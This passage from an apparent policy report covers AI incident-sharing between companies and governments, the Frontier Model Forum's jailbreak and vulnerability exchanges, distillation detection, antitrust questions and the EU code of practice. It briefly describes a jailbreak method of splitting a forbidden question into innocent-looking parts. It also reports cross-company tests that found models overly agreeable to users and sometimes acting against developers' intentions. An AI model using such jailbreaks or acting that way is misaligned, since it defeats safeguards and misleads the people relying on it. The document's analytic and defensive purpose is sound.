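That might be enough to persuade Beijing to wait for more evidence before retaliating. If Washington sent the message equally often in both cases, the message would leave the probability at 50%. The channel is therefore more useful if each side has a record of honest reports, which is a reason to use it for minor incidents first.

If no message arrives, the probability of an accident falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. Beijing might then retaliate over an accident that Washington had not reported because the company had not yet told anyone. So a channel that both sides expect to work could make such retaliation more likely if domestic reporting is slow.

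Routine contact can help to build such a record. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build confidence, though he doubted that the relationship would allow much more than the September results. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the military commentator Song Zhongping making a similar case for regular talks between the two navies. Both governments have an interest in presenting such talks as useful, and avoided misunderstandings rarely leave evidence. But the talks require few resources, and officials who already know their counterparts should find it easier to judge a warning.

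## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, 2025 to 2026

Six American companies had begun to exchange warnings in private while governments were still working out how to warn each other about AI incidents. The companies do so under an agreement that every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum has not published the text, so almost everything outsiders know about it comes from the Forum's summaries.

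### From the founding to the agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after accepting the White House commitments. Their joint statement, in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, listed its aims as identifying good practice, supporting safety research and setting up "trusted, secure mechanisms" through which companies and governments could share information about risks. The founders said they would follow the cybersecurity industry's approach to disclosure, which usually means telling whoever can fix a flaw before telling the public. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*.

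The Frontier Model Forum took twenty months to introduce its sharing mechanism. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members' experts and lawyers spent about a year defining what companies could share and setting up legal protections. Meanwhile, the Forum practised sharing material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other companies.

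The members fund and control the Forum. Its board has one representative from each company, mostly policy executives, and its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The founders also promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds. The Forum's *Our mission* page still announced one in 2024, but the current page mentions only the members' own board. If the advisory board exists, it has no visible role, and nobody outside the six companies appears to have a formal right to check how the agreement works.

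### What the members share

The agreement covers three kinds of information. The definitions below are the Forum's, and the examples use the invented developers Alder and Birch.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data | Alder finds that splitting a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts defeats its safeguards, and sends Birch the prompts |
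| Threats | Attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Alder notices a group probing the servers that hold its model weights, and sends Birch the group's network addresses |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting without human control | Alder's tests show that a new model can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a virus, and Alder suggests that Birch run the same test |

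Warnings about capabilities are the most commercially sensitive, because they can reveal to a rival how good the sender's next model is. The agreement doesn't require companies to share everything. In the month of the signing, the Forum proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests, one for the public, one for trusted experts only and one for the company alone. The annual report calls this the members' preliminary thinking.

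### Rules on use and confidentiality

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026 gives the most detailed public account of the rules. A company that receives information may use it only for nine listed purposes. These include improving its detection of attacks, designing safety tests, strengthening safeguards, repairing its own systems, doing safety research, and generating artificial training data to correct a known safety gap in a model.

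Product planning and pricing are not on the list. If Birch learns that Alder's unreleased model is unusually good at virology, Birch may add a virology test to its own evaluations but may not bring forward a launch because of it. This limit would be hard to enforce, since people can't forget what they have read. The Forum says it brings together the teams that work on technical fixes, which should help as long as those teams don't also advise on release dates.

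The Forum also says that its "legal and technical infrastructure" keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law, but it does not explain how. The public summaries leave out whether a sender can stay anonymous, whether lawyers review each message, how quickly members receive warnings and what happens to a member that misuses one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, likewise found the details of implementation and use unclear.

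Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of the technical system might help an attacker break into what would be a very valuable collection of jailbreaks. But the Forum could publish the legal terms without that risk. Readers could then check whether Alder could sue Birch for misusing a warning or could only complain and stop sharing.

Sharing is also voluntary, so a member can apparently receive warnings without sending any. There are only six members and they deal with each other repeatedly, so the others might notice and withhold warnings in return. This would be harder to notice if senders were anonymous.

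### What the companies have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test questions for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate scientist or an attacker. By May, the Forum was crediting the exchanges with concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

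It gave no figures and described no individual case. By contrast, the companies' accounts of testing by CAISI included the product's name, a description of the attack and how quickly OpenAI fixed the flaw. The Forum could publish a few old cases in similar detail once members have fixed the flaws involved. Until it does, the evidence supports the claim that members share information, but gives little indication of how often they do so or how much it helps.

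Outsiders can inspect one recent product of the members' cooperation, a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that an assessor scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four things: how much ability it adds beyond what existing tools offer, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Added ability counts most, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is a minor problem even if anyone can use it.

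A common scale would help companies decide which warnings to send first. It might also have helped in the June 2026 dispute over the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. If weaker models could write the same exploit, as Anthropic said, the technique should score at or near zero for added ability. But Anthropic has an interest in how such scales work, and after restoring Fable it published an early draft of its own, developed with partners in its Project Glasswing.

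The Frontier Model Forum says in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* that it still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. It is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. Executives from all five members other than Meta endorsed the scale in the announcement, but Meta's absence alone doesn't show that it objects.

Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Forum, and a jailbreak that one finds in the other's model fits the first category. There appears to be no public account of whether the Fable warning went through the Forum's channel.

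### Who is missing

SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, is not a member, and neither is any start-up or smaller developer, as Just Security points out. Their absence weakens the system, because an attacker who loses access to one model can try the same jailbreak on a model whose developer never received the warning.

The Forum's definition of a frontier model does not explain the gap in its membership. A model qualifies if it outperforms everything that has been widely available for at least a year, so a company some months behind the leaders can still meet the test. Applicants must also have the resources to develop or deploy such models at scale, a record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute. Those conditions could exclude some companies, and others may not want to join. In February 2026 the Forum said it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with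 other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this, and on ways to share with governments.

### Distillation as a test case

The members have an unusually strong common interest in preventing unauthorised distillation, because rivals who copy their models can undercut all of them and a copy may lack the original's safeguards. US officials estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person familiar with their findings cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

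The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes several ways to copy a model that go beyond collecting its answers. A copier may try to extract the written reasoning behind an answer, which developers usually hide. It may also ask the stronger model to correct the weaker one's reasoning, or to grade answers and explain the grades, since the explanations are also useful for training.

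All of these methods have innocent uses. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that distillation is now a common way to create training data, and that people largely accept its use by researchers who aren't building a commercial competitor. A developer therefore can't tell from a few prompts alone whether someone is copying its model.

This is where pooling would help. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, lists four kinds of signal that companies could compare:

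- details of suspicious accounts;
- the networks from which requests come;
- patterns of behaviour, such as thousands of accounts asking similar questions at the same hour;
- hashed prompts.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same code, but it is hard to recover the text from the code. Alder and Birch could compare hashes to find out whether both had received the same prompts, without showing each other what their customers had written. The method would miss prompts that differed by even one word, because changing a word changes the code.

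Suppose Alder and Birch share 100,000 heavy users, of whom 100 are copiers. Alder's detection system catches 90% of the copiers but also wrongly flags 1% of the other users. It flags 90 copiers and 999 honest customers, so only about 8% of the customers it flags are copiers. If Birch's system is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, both companies will flag 81 copiers and about 10 honest customers. Almost 90% of the customers on both lists are copiers. These figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is optimistic, since an honest company that generates a lot of training data would look suspicious to both developers. Even so, comparing lists could make it much safer for the developers to act on their suspicions.

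Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that violates their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. FDD, a Washington think tank, called the move a strong first step in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). It is not publicly known which of the four signals the companies have exchanged. Bloomberg's sources said that sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

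Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, was more specific when he testified to Congress. Just Security quotes him as saying that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation" about countering it, again because of antitrust concerns. He also said distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

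The distinction between identifying and countering makes legal sense. If Alder tells Birch that an account looks suspicious, Birch can investigate and make its own decision. But if they agree that both will block the account, its owner could accuse them of a boycott, and about one in ten of the suspects in the example is innocent. Just Security discusses a riskier countermeasure, in which several developers would at first release their best models only to trusted customers. They would act together because a copier needs access to just one of the models. Competitors would then be agreeing to limit supply, which courts may treat as per se illegal.

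In *The AI Security Landscape*, written testimony dated 4 June 2026, Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on what companies may share, especially about distillation. He mentioned export control law as well as antitrust law, and wanted to know when information that companies volunteer to agencies might become public. So even a complete antitrust exemption would not resolve all of the members' legal concerns.

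Companies can also do a lot alone. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models, and Google and OpenAI also published warnings. A public warning reaches every developer and requires no agreement with a rival, but it also reveals to the copiers what the company has noticed. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that the industry's defences are necessary but insufficient. It points to export controls on chips as another tool, because large-scale distillation still takes substantial computing power.

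### Testing each other's models

Members also cooperate outside the agreement. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models to find problems that their own tests might have missed. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the companies also tested how readily the models made up facts or acted against their developers' intentions.

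Each company used tests it had already developed for its own models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both relaxed some of the external safeguards around their models so they would not interrupt the tests. According to the reports the companies published in August, Anthropic found that o3 generally behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Most of the models from both companies were sometimes too eager to agree with the user.

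OpenAI found that the Claude models followed their developers' instructions well when users tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on some jailbreak tests. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. The comparisons are rough because each company knew its own models and tests much better than its rival's. Still, both learned of weaknesses in products they were already selling.

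The exercise was also relatively easy to defend under antitrust law because neither company had to reveal an unreleased model or promise to delay a release, and both published their results.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a larger collaboration around its Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. The company gave access to more than 40 organisations that maintain important software and infrastructure, rather than releasing the model to the public. They included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. The partners could use the model only to find and fix flaws, and were to share what they learned with one another.

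Singh, writing for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, argues that the project risks breaching section 1 of the Sherman Act because the partners exchange sensitive information and shut other companies out. The Justice Department has said that an information exchange can be illegal even if it doesn't lead to price fixing. As for the companies shut out, Google can repair its browser with Mythos while makers of competing browsers wait, and CrowdStrike gets a head start over smaller security companies. Singh thinks a court could regard this as a collective refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be per se illegal.

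The antitrust argument against sharing information looks weak, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects this kind of exchange. But the Act's antitrust exemption does not cover boycotts, so it cannot be used to answer the argument about exclusion.

Anthropic could answer that it chose the partners itself. Since *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the Supreme Court has accepted that a company may normally decide whom to deal with, and a boycott under section 1 requires an agreement. The outcome would therefore depend largely on whether Google, Microsoft or other partners had any say over who else received access. If they did, a plaintiff could rely on *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). In that case the Court refused to condemn a buying group automatically for expelling a member, but suggested that it might condemn a group automatically if the group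 had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Singh could argue that competitors needed early access to Mythos. Anthropic could reply that the restriction was temporary, and that giving everyone access at once would have let attackers use the model before defenders had fixed any vulnerabilities.

In his testimony, Meserole presents Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as ways to strengthen defenders. Singh doubts that companies should judge the security risks of powerful models for themselves, though she does not dispute that those risks exist. She recalls that OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous, and that the large-scale harm it feared did not follow.

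As a modest remedy, she proposes that Anthropic ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge an arrangement. Officials could look at how long the exclusive access lasts, and at whether partners use Mythos to improve their products as well as to secure them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several such letters to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate. A letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, but it would give the excluded companies some assurance that somebody outside the project had examined it.

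### A government centre and a clearinghouse

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, modelled on those that banks and electricity companies use. Singh describes it as a supervised arrangement under the Department of Homeland Security for passing AI security warnings to critical infrastructure. Bloomberg reported that the administration wanted the centre partly to help companies act against distillation. The centre was still a plan when Singh wrote in spring 2026, and she hoped it would remove the need for private groups such as Glasswing.

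A warning centre would probably replace only part of what the Forum and Glasswing do. A water company needs to know that attackers are using AI to exploit a particular pump controller, but has little use for details of a jailbreak that only the model's developer can fix. Glasswing also gives its partners a powerful model to work with, which a warning centre would not. The Treasury's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is closer in purpose to Glasswing because it deals with flaws in ordinary software. Flaws in AI models are mainly handled by the Forum.

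Meserole would rather the government strengthen existing channels than create new institutions, because the people involved already trust each other. He runs one of those channels, which may explain his preference, but it is reasonable to expect new institutions to take longer, given how long the Forum's six members took to agree on terms. However, relying on the Forum's channel would leave out SpaceXAI and the start-ups unless the Forum opens it to them, while a government centre could admit companies that the Forum's members would not choose.

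### Antitrust fear or commercial rivalry?

The Just Security article calls fear of antitrust law a central reason that developers don't cooperate more, but accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also play a part. It reports that employees of leading developers often say in private that company lawyers are the obstacle. These accounts deserve some weight, but their sources are not neutral. The article was written by contributors to the Schiff–Banks bill, a proposed antitrust exemption, and developers would benefit from such an exemption. It is also easier for employees to blame lawyers than to admit that their company doesn't want to help a competitor.

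Distillation is the best evidence for the antitrust explanation. All the members lose money when others copy their models, so they have comparatively little competitive reason to hold back. Yet they have reportedly stopped short of discussing countermeasures, which is roughly where the legal risk increases. Rivalry may still contribute, since a list of suspicious accounts can reveal a developer's customers, and a joint restriction on access would cost some members more sales than others.

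Antitrust law is a much less convincing explanation for the missing members. Six competitors already share information under the agreement, and it is hard to see why adding SpaceXAI would create a fundamentally different legal problem. Leaving competitors out can also carry antitrust risks, as the argument about Glasswing shows. Nor does fear of antitrust law explain why the agreement's text is unpublished, since publishing the rules against commercial use would, if anything, help reassure regulators.

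The same companies evidently accept some antitrust risk when they want something enough. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body that would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and hope to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that they had first wanted federal oversight. A standards body run by three leading competitors carries obvious antitrust risks, but the companies may see it as easier to defend than joint action against particular customers.

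Better evidence would come from comparing pieces of information that differ in only one respect. A break-in at a developer's servers and a jailbreak can be equally embarrassing, but the 2015 law clearly protects warnings about the break-in and may not cover warnings about the jailbreak. If members report break-ins promptly but withhold information about jailbreaks, legal uncertainty is probably the reason. Two jailbreaks of the same kind carry much the same legal risk, even if one affects an old model and the other affects a model due for release next month. If members share only the first, rivalry is the more likely reason, although a company might also be waiting until it has a fix.

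The Forum could publish the necessary figures without revealing any flaw: how many warnings members sent in each category, how long they waited before sending them, and whether the model was already on sale. Company lawyers could add how many requests to contact a rival they had refused, and why. If Congress passed the Schiff–Banks bill, comparing the figures from before and after would help test its effect. If fear of antitrust law had prevented talks on countering distillation, those talks should begin soon after the bill passed.

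## Technical standards and the EU code of practice, 2025 to 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks is voluntary, as most technical standards are at first. Experts agree on how to test or manage something and publish the result, which binds no one until a legislature, customer or court gives it some effect. The EU has taken an unusual approach to the most capable AI models, letting companies follow a voluntary code to show that they are meeting compulsory duties.

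### How a technical document gains legal force

Some US state laws refer to technical standards or frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but lets them choose which standards. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar recognised framework.

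European law has a stronger tool, the presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks the official European standards bodies to write a standard for a particular legal requirement. If the Commission is satisfied with the text, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following this "harmonised standard" meets the requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If Alder, the invented developer, sold software for screening job applicants and followed the standard, a regulator would have to show that Alder's procedures did not meet the requirement, whereas without the standard Alder would have to show that they did. Companies may ignore the standard and interpret the law for themselves, as the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* points out.

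Customers can make a standard a condition of purchase. A bank might refuse to buy from Alder unless Alder holds a certificate under an international standard, even if no law requires it.

Finally, a court can treat a standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Following common practice helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners had fitted them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter of the EU code as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. An American plaintiff could try citing it against a developer that never signed it, though no court appears to have ruled on that argument.

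### Three standards compared

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | International standards bodies, 2023 | US government agency, 2023 | European standards bodies, 2026 |
| **What it requires** | A management system for AI, with a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, and internal audits | Nothing; it suggests activities under the headings govern, map, measure and manage | A quality system for complying with the EU's AI Act, covering design, data, testing and monitoring after sale |
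| **Who checks** | A private certification body, if the company wants a certificate | Nobody, unless a customer or statute provides for it | Often the company itself, with an outside body for some products; regulators can check later |
| **Legal effect** | Mostly through contracts | Mostly through contracts, and a defence in Texas | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI risks, but not that the risks are low, because the company sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

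The European Commission considered letting companies use ISO/IEC 42001 to meet Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as recruitment software, to have a quality management system. It told the EU's Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it had ruled this out because of "foundational differences" over what counts as a risk. ISO management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A biased recruitment tool that never loses its maker a customer could therefore be a small risk under the ISO definition, even if it is a serious one under the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess effects on people, but the Commission wanted a standard built around the Act.

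None of these documents tells a frontier developer when a model is too dangerous to release. The EU code comes closer.

### Who wrote the EU code

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. No harmonised standards existed for those models, so the Act provided for codes of practice in the meantime. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) for the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the code as a whole, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025.

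The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies to providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The drafters wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models.

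### What the safety chapter requires

Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify the systemic risks it poses, test it, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. The signatory must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.

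The signatory then explains its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a Model Report. The report must state the conditions under which the signatory's justification would no longer hold, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes how the signatory expects to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the signatory normally sends an updated report at least every six months.

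Independent evaluators get free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

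The rules on responsibility inside the company are unusually specific. A company can satisfy them, for example, by putting risk monitoring under an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, provides a detailed checklist because this part of the commitment most needs clarification.

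The chapter encourages companies to share testing methods and infrastructure, and notes that they may need agreements to do so. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of risk, and may base these estimates on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Joint forecasts could reveal release plans, and the code does not exempt companies from competition law. Alder and Birch would be safer giving their estimates to an independent body that published only a combined range.

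### One duty, from the Act to OpenAI's framework

Article 55 of the Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". It does not specify how much risk is too much.

The code sets out a procedure for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each risk, a company normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It has to justify the tiers, allow a safety margin for errors in its tests, and describe the safeguards each tier will require. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before proceeding. The company records this in a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, though the public may see only a summary.

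The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" tier if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the "Critical" tier, where a model could for example help an expert create a dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that the company has since set out how its practices match the EU code of practice.

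The 2025 framework lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a High-tier model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under the code, however, the company has to show that the risk from its model is acceptable, and it may not be enough to show that the model adds little to a danger someone else has created.

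Much of this in the code comes from existing practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches the third draft, measure by measure, with what leading companies had already published. But a framework written before the code may lack some of the new elements, such as the timeline estimates. For companies starting afresh, METR, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, has drafted a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for a hypothetical developer.

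The main change from the Seoul commitments is that a regulator can now question a company's thresholds. The company still proposes them, and words such as "appropriate" leave much open to dispute.

### Who signed and what they gain

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

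Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either. The Act still applies to all four companies if they put covered models on the EU market.

Signing the code makes it easier to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories discuss how to apply the code in a joint taskforce chaired by the AI Office. According to the law firm Bristows, they had an informal grace period until 2 August 2026, during which the AI Office would work with them on problems. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

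But only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains in an update from October 2026, so signatories to the code do not get one. The AI Office can therefore accept that Alder follows the code and still find that it has broken the Act. A breach of the code is not automatically a breach of the Act, though it would be awkward evidence against a company that had chosen the code as its way of complying.

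### What the AI Office can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

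These powers do not yet apply to every model. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests, about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, went to developers including some of the most advanced. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) noted that the requests did not establish that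 anyone had broken the law. The Commission does not appear to have fined any company under these rules.

Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The code's drafters had recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit, with higher pay and faster recruitment. A small team can read Model Reports and ask good questions, but it will struggle to repeat many of the tests.

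### Why the harmonised standards are late

The first European standards for the Act concern high-risk systems rather than frontier models.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards by April 2025 |
| February 2025 | A Commission review found problems in the drafts |
| June 2025 | The Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August 2025, which the bodies also missed |
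| July 2026 | An amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were missing |
| October 2026 | The Commission cited the first standard, EN 18286 |

By late October the other standards were still in development, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The amendment did not change the schedule for those models' duties, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

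The delay is partly due to the Commission making its first request before the Act was final, so the experts started with an unfinished law. They had to cover ten areas, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. In its 2025 review, the Commission objected to the drafts' scope, their level of technical detail and how they fitted together. Because ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, the committee also had to write its own quality management standard.

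The normal procedure is slow too, since drafts need broad agreement, a public consultation and a vote of national standards bodies. In autumn 2025 the board that oversees the work took two decisions to help the AI committee, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Among other things, they let the committee publish delayed standards without a separate final vote if the consultation vote was positive. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for a European standard from six years to four. Four years is still a long time in frontier AI, which is a good reason to use a code that experts can write in nine months.

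### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and companies have strong reasons to send staff to their AI committee. An engineer who spends several years in its meetings can steer the standard towards methods their employer already uses, but a small company may not be able to spare anyone to attend.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 143 committee members in January 2025 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The two figures may cover different people, and an "independent" expert can have corporate clients. Outsiders can't easily resolve the discrepancy, because the membership list does not give employers and the code of conduct limits what participants can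 reveal about who else took part.

The EU funds some opposing groups, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC for work on standards of all kinds. Both take part in the AI committee, but the Commission acknowledges that such groups struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude AI companies and the expertise the committee needs. This is a fair objection to banning members with conflicts, but it doesn't apply to publishing the names of members' employers.

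On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the European Commission. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. EU courts treat harmonised standards as part of EU law and have required public access to finished ones. The courts have not decided whether the public can see minutes or lists of participants.

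A standard can exclude rivals even if every requirement has a plausible safety purpose. For example, a standard might require every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. This would help in an emergency, but developers of downloadable models could not comply, because copies would already be on other people's computers. The EU code makes some allowance for these developers by ending their duty to protect a model's weights from theft once they publish them.

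### How US antitrust law treats standards bodies

American courts accept that a standard can restrict competition and still be legal, since buyers benefit from products that are safe and work together. But they look closely at how the standards body reached its decision. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring opposed a proposal to allow plastic conduit under a widely used fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. Allied Tube, one of the steel producers, argued that it was merely trying to influence legislation, because many governments adopted the code as law. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, and Indian Head, a plastic conduit producer, kept its award of $3.8 million, before trebling.

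A standards body can be liable as well. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), volunteers on the society's boiler committee helped produce a letter suggesting that Hydrolevel's safety device broke the society's code. One volunteer worked for Hydrolevel's main rival, whose sales staff used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device. The Court held the society liable because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority.

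The 2004 extension of the National Cooperative Research Act reduces this risk for standards bodies, but not for the companies that take part in them. It guarantees a body rule-of-reason review and limits damages only if the body works by consensus and has open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and a way to appeal. The protection does not cover price fixing or market division.

### The September 2026 proposals

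On 21 September 2026, OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards for frontier AI. It argued that common standards would make safety testing less fragmented, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). A developer could then run one set of tests instead of a different set for each country. The White House accord signed eight days later also promises common standards.

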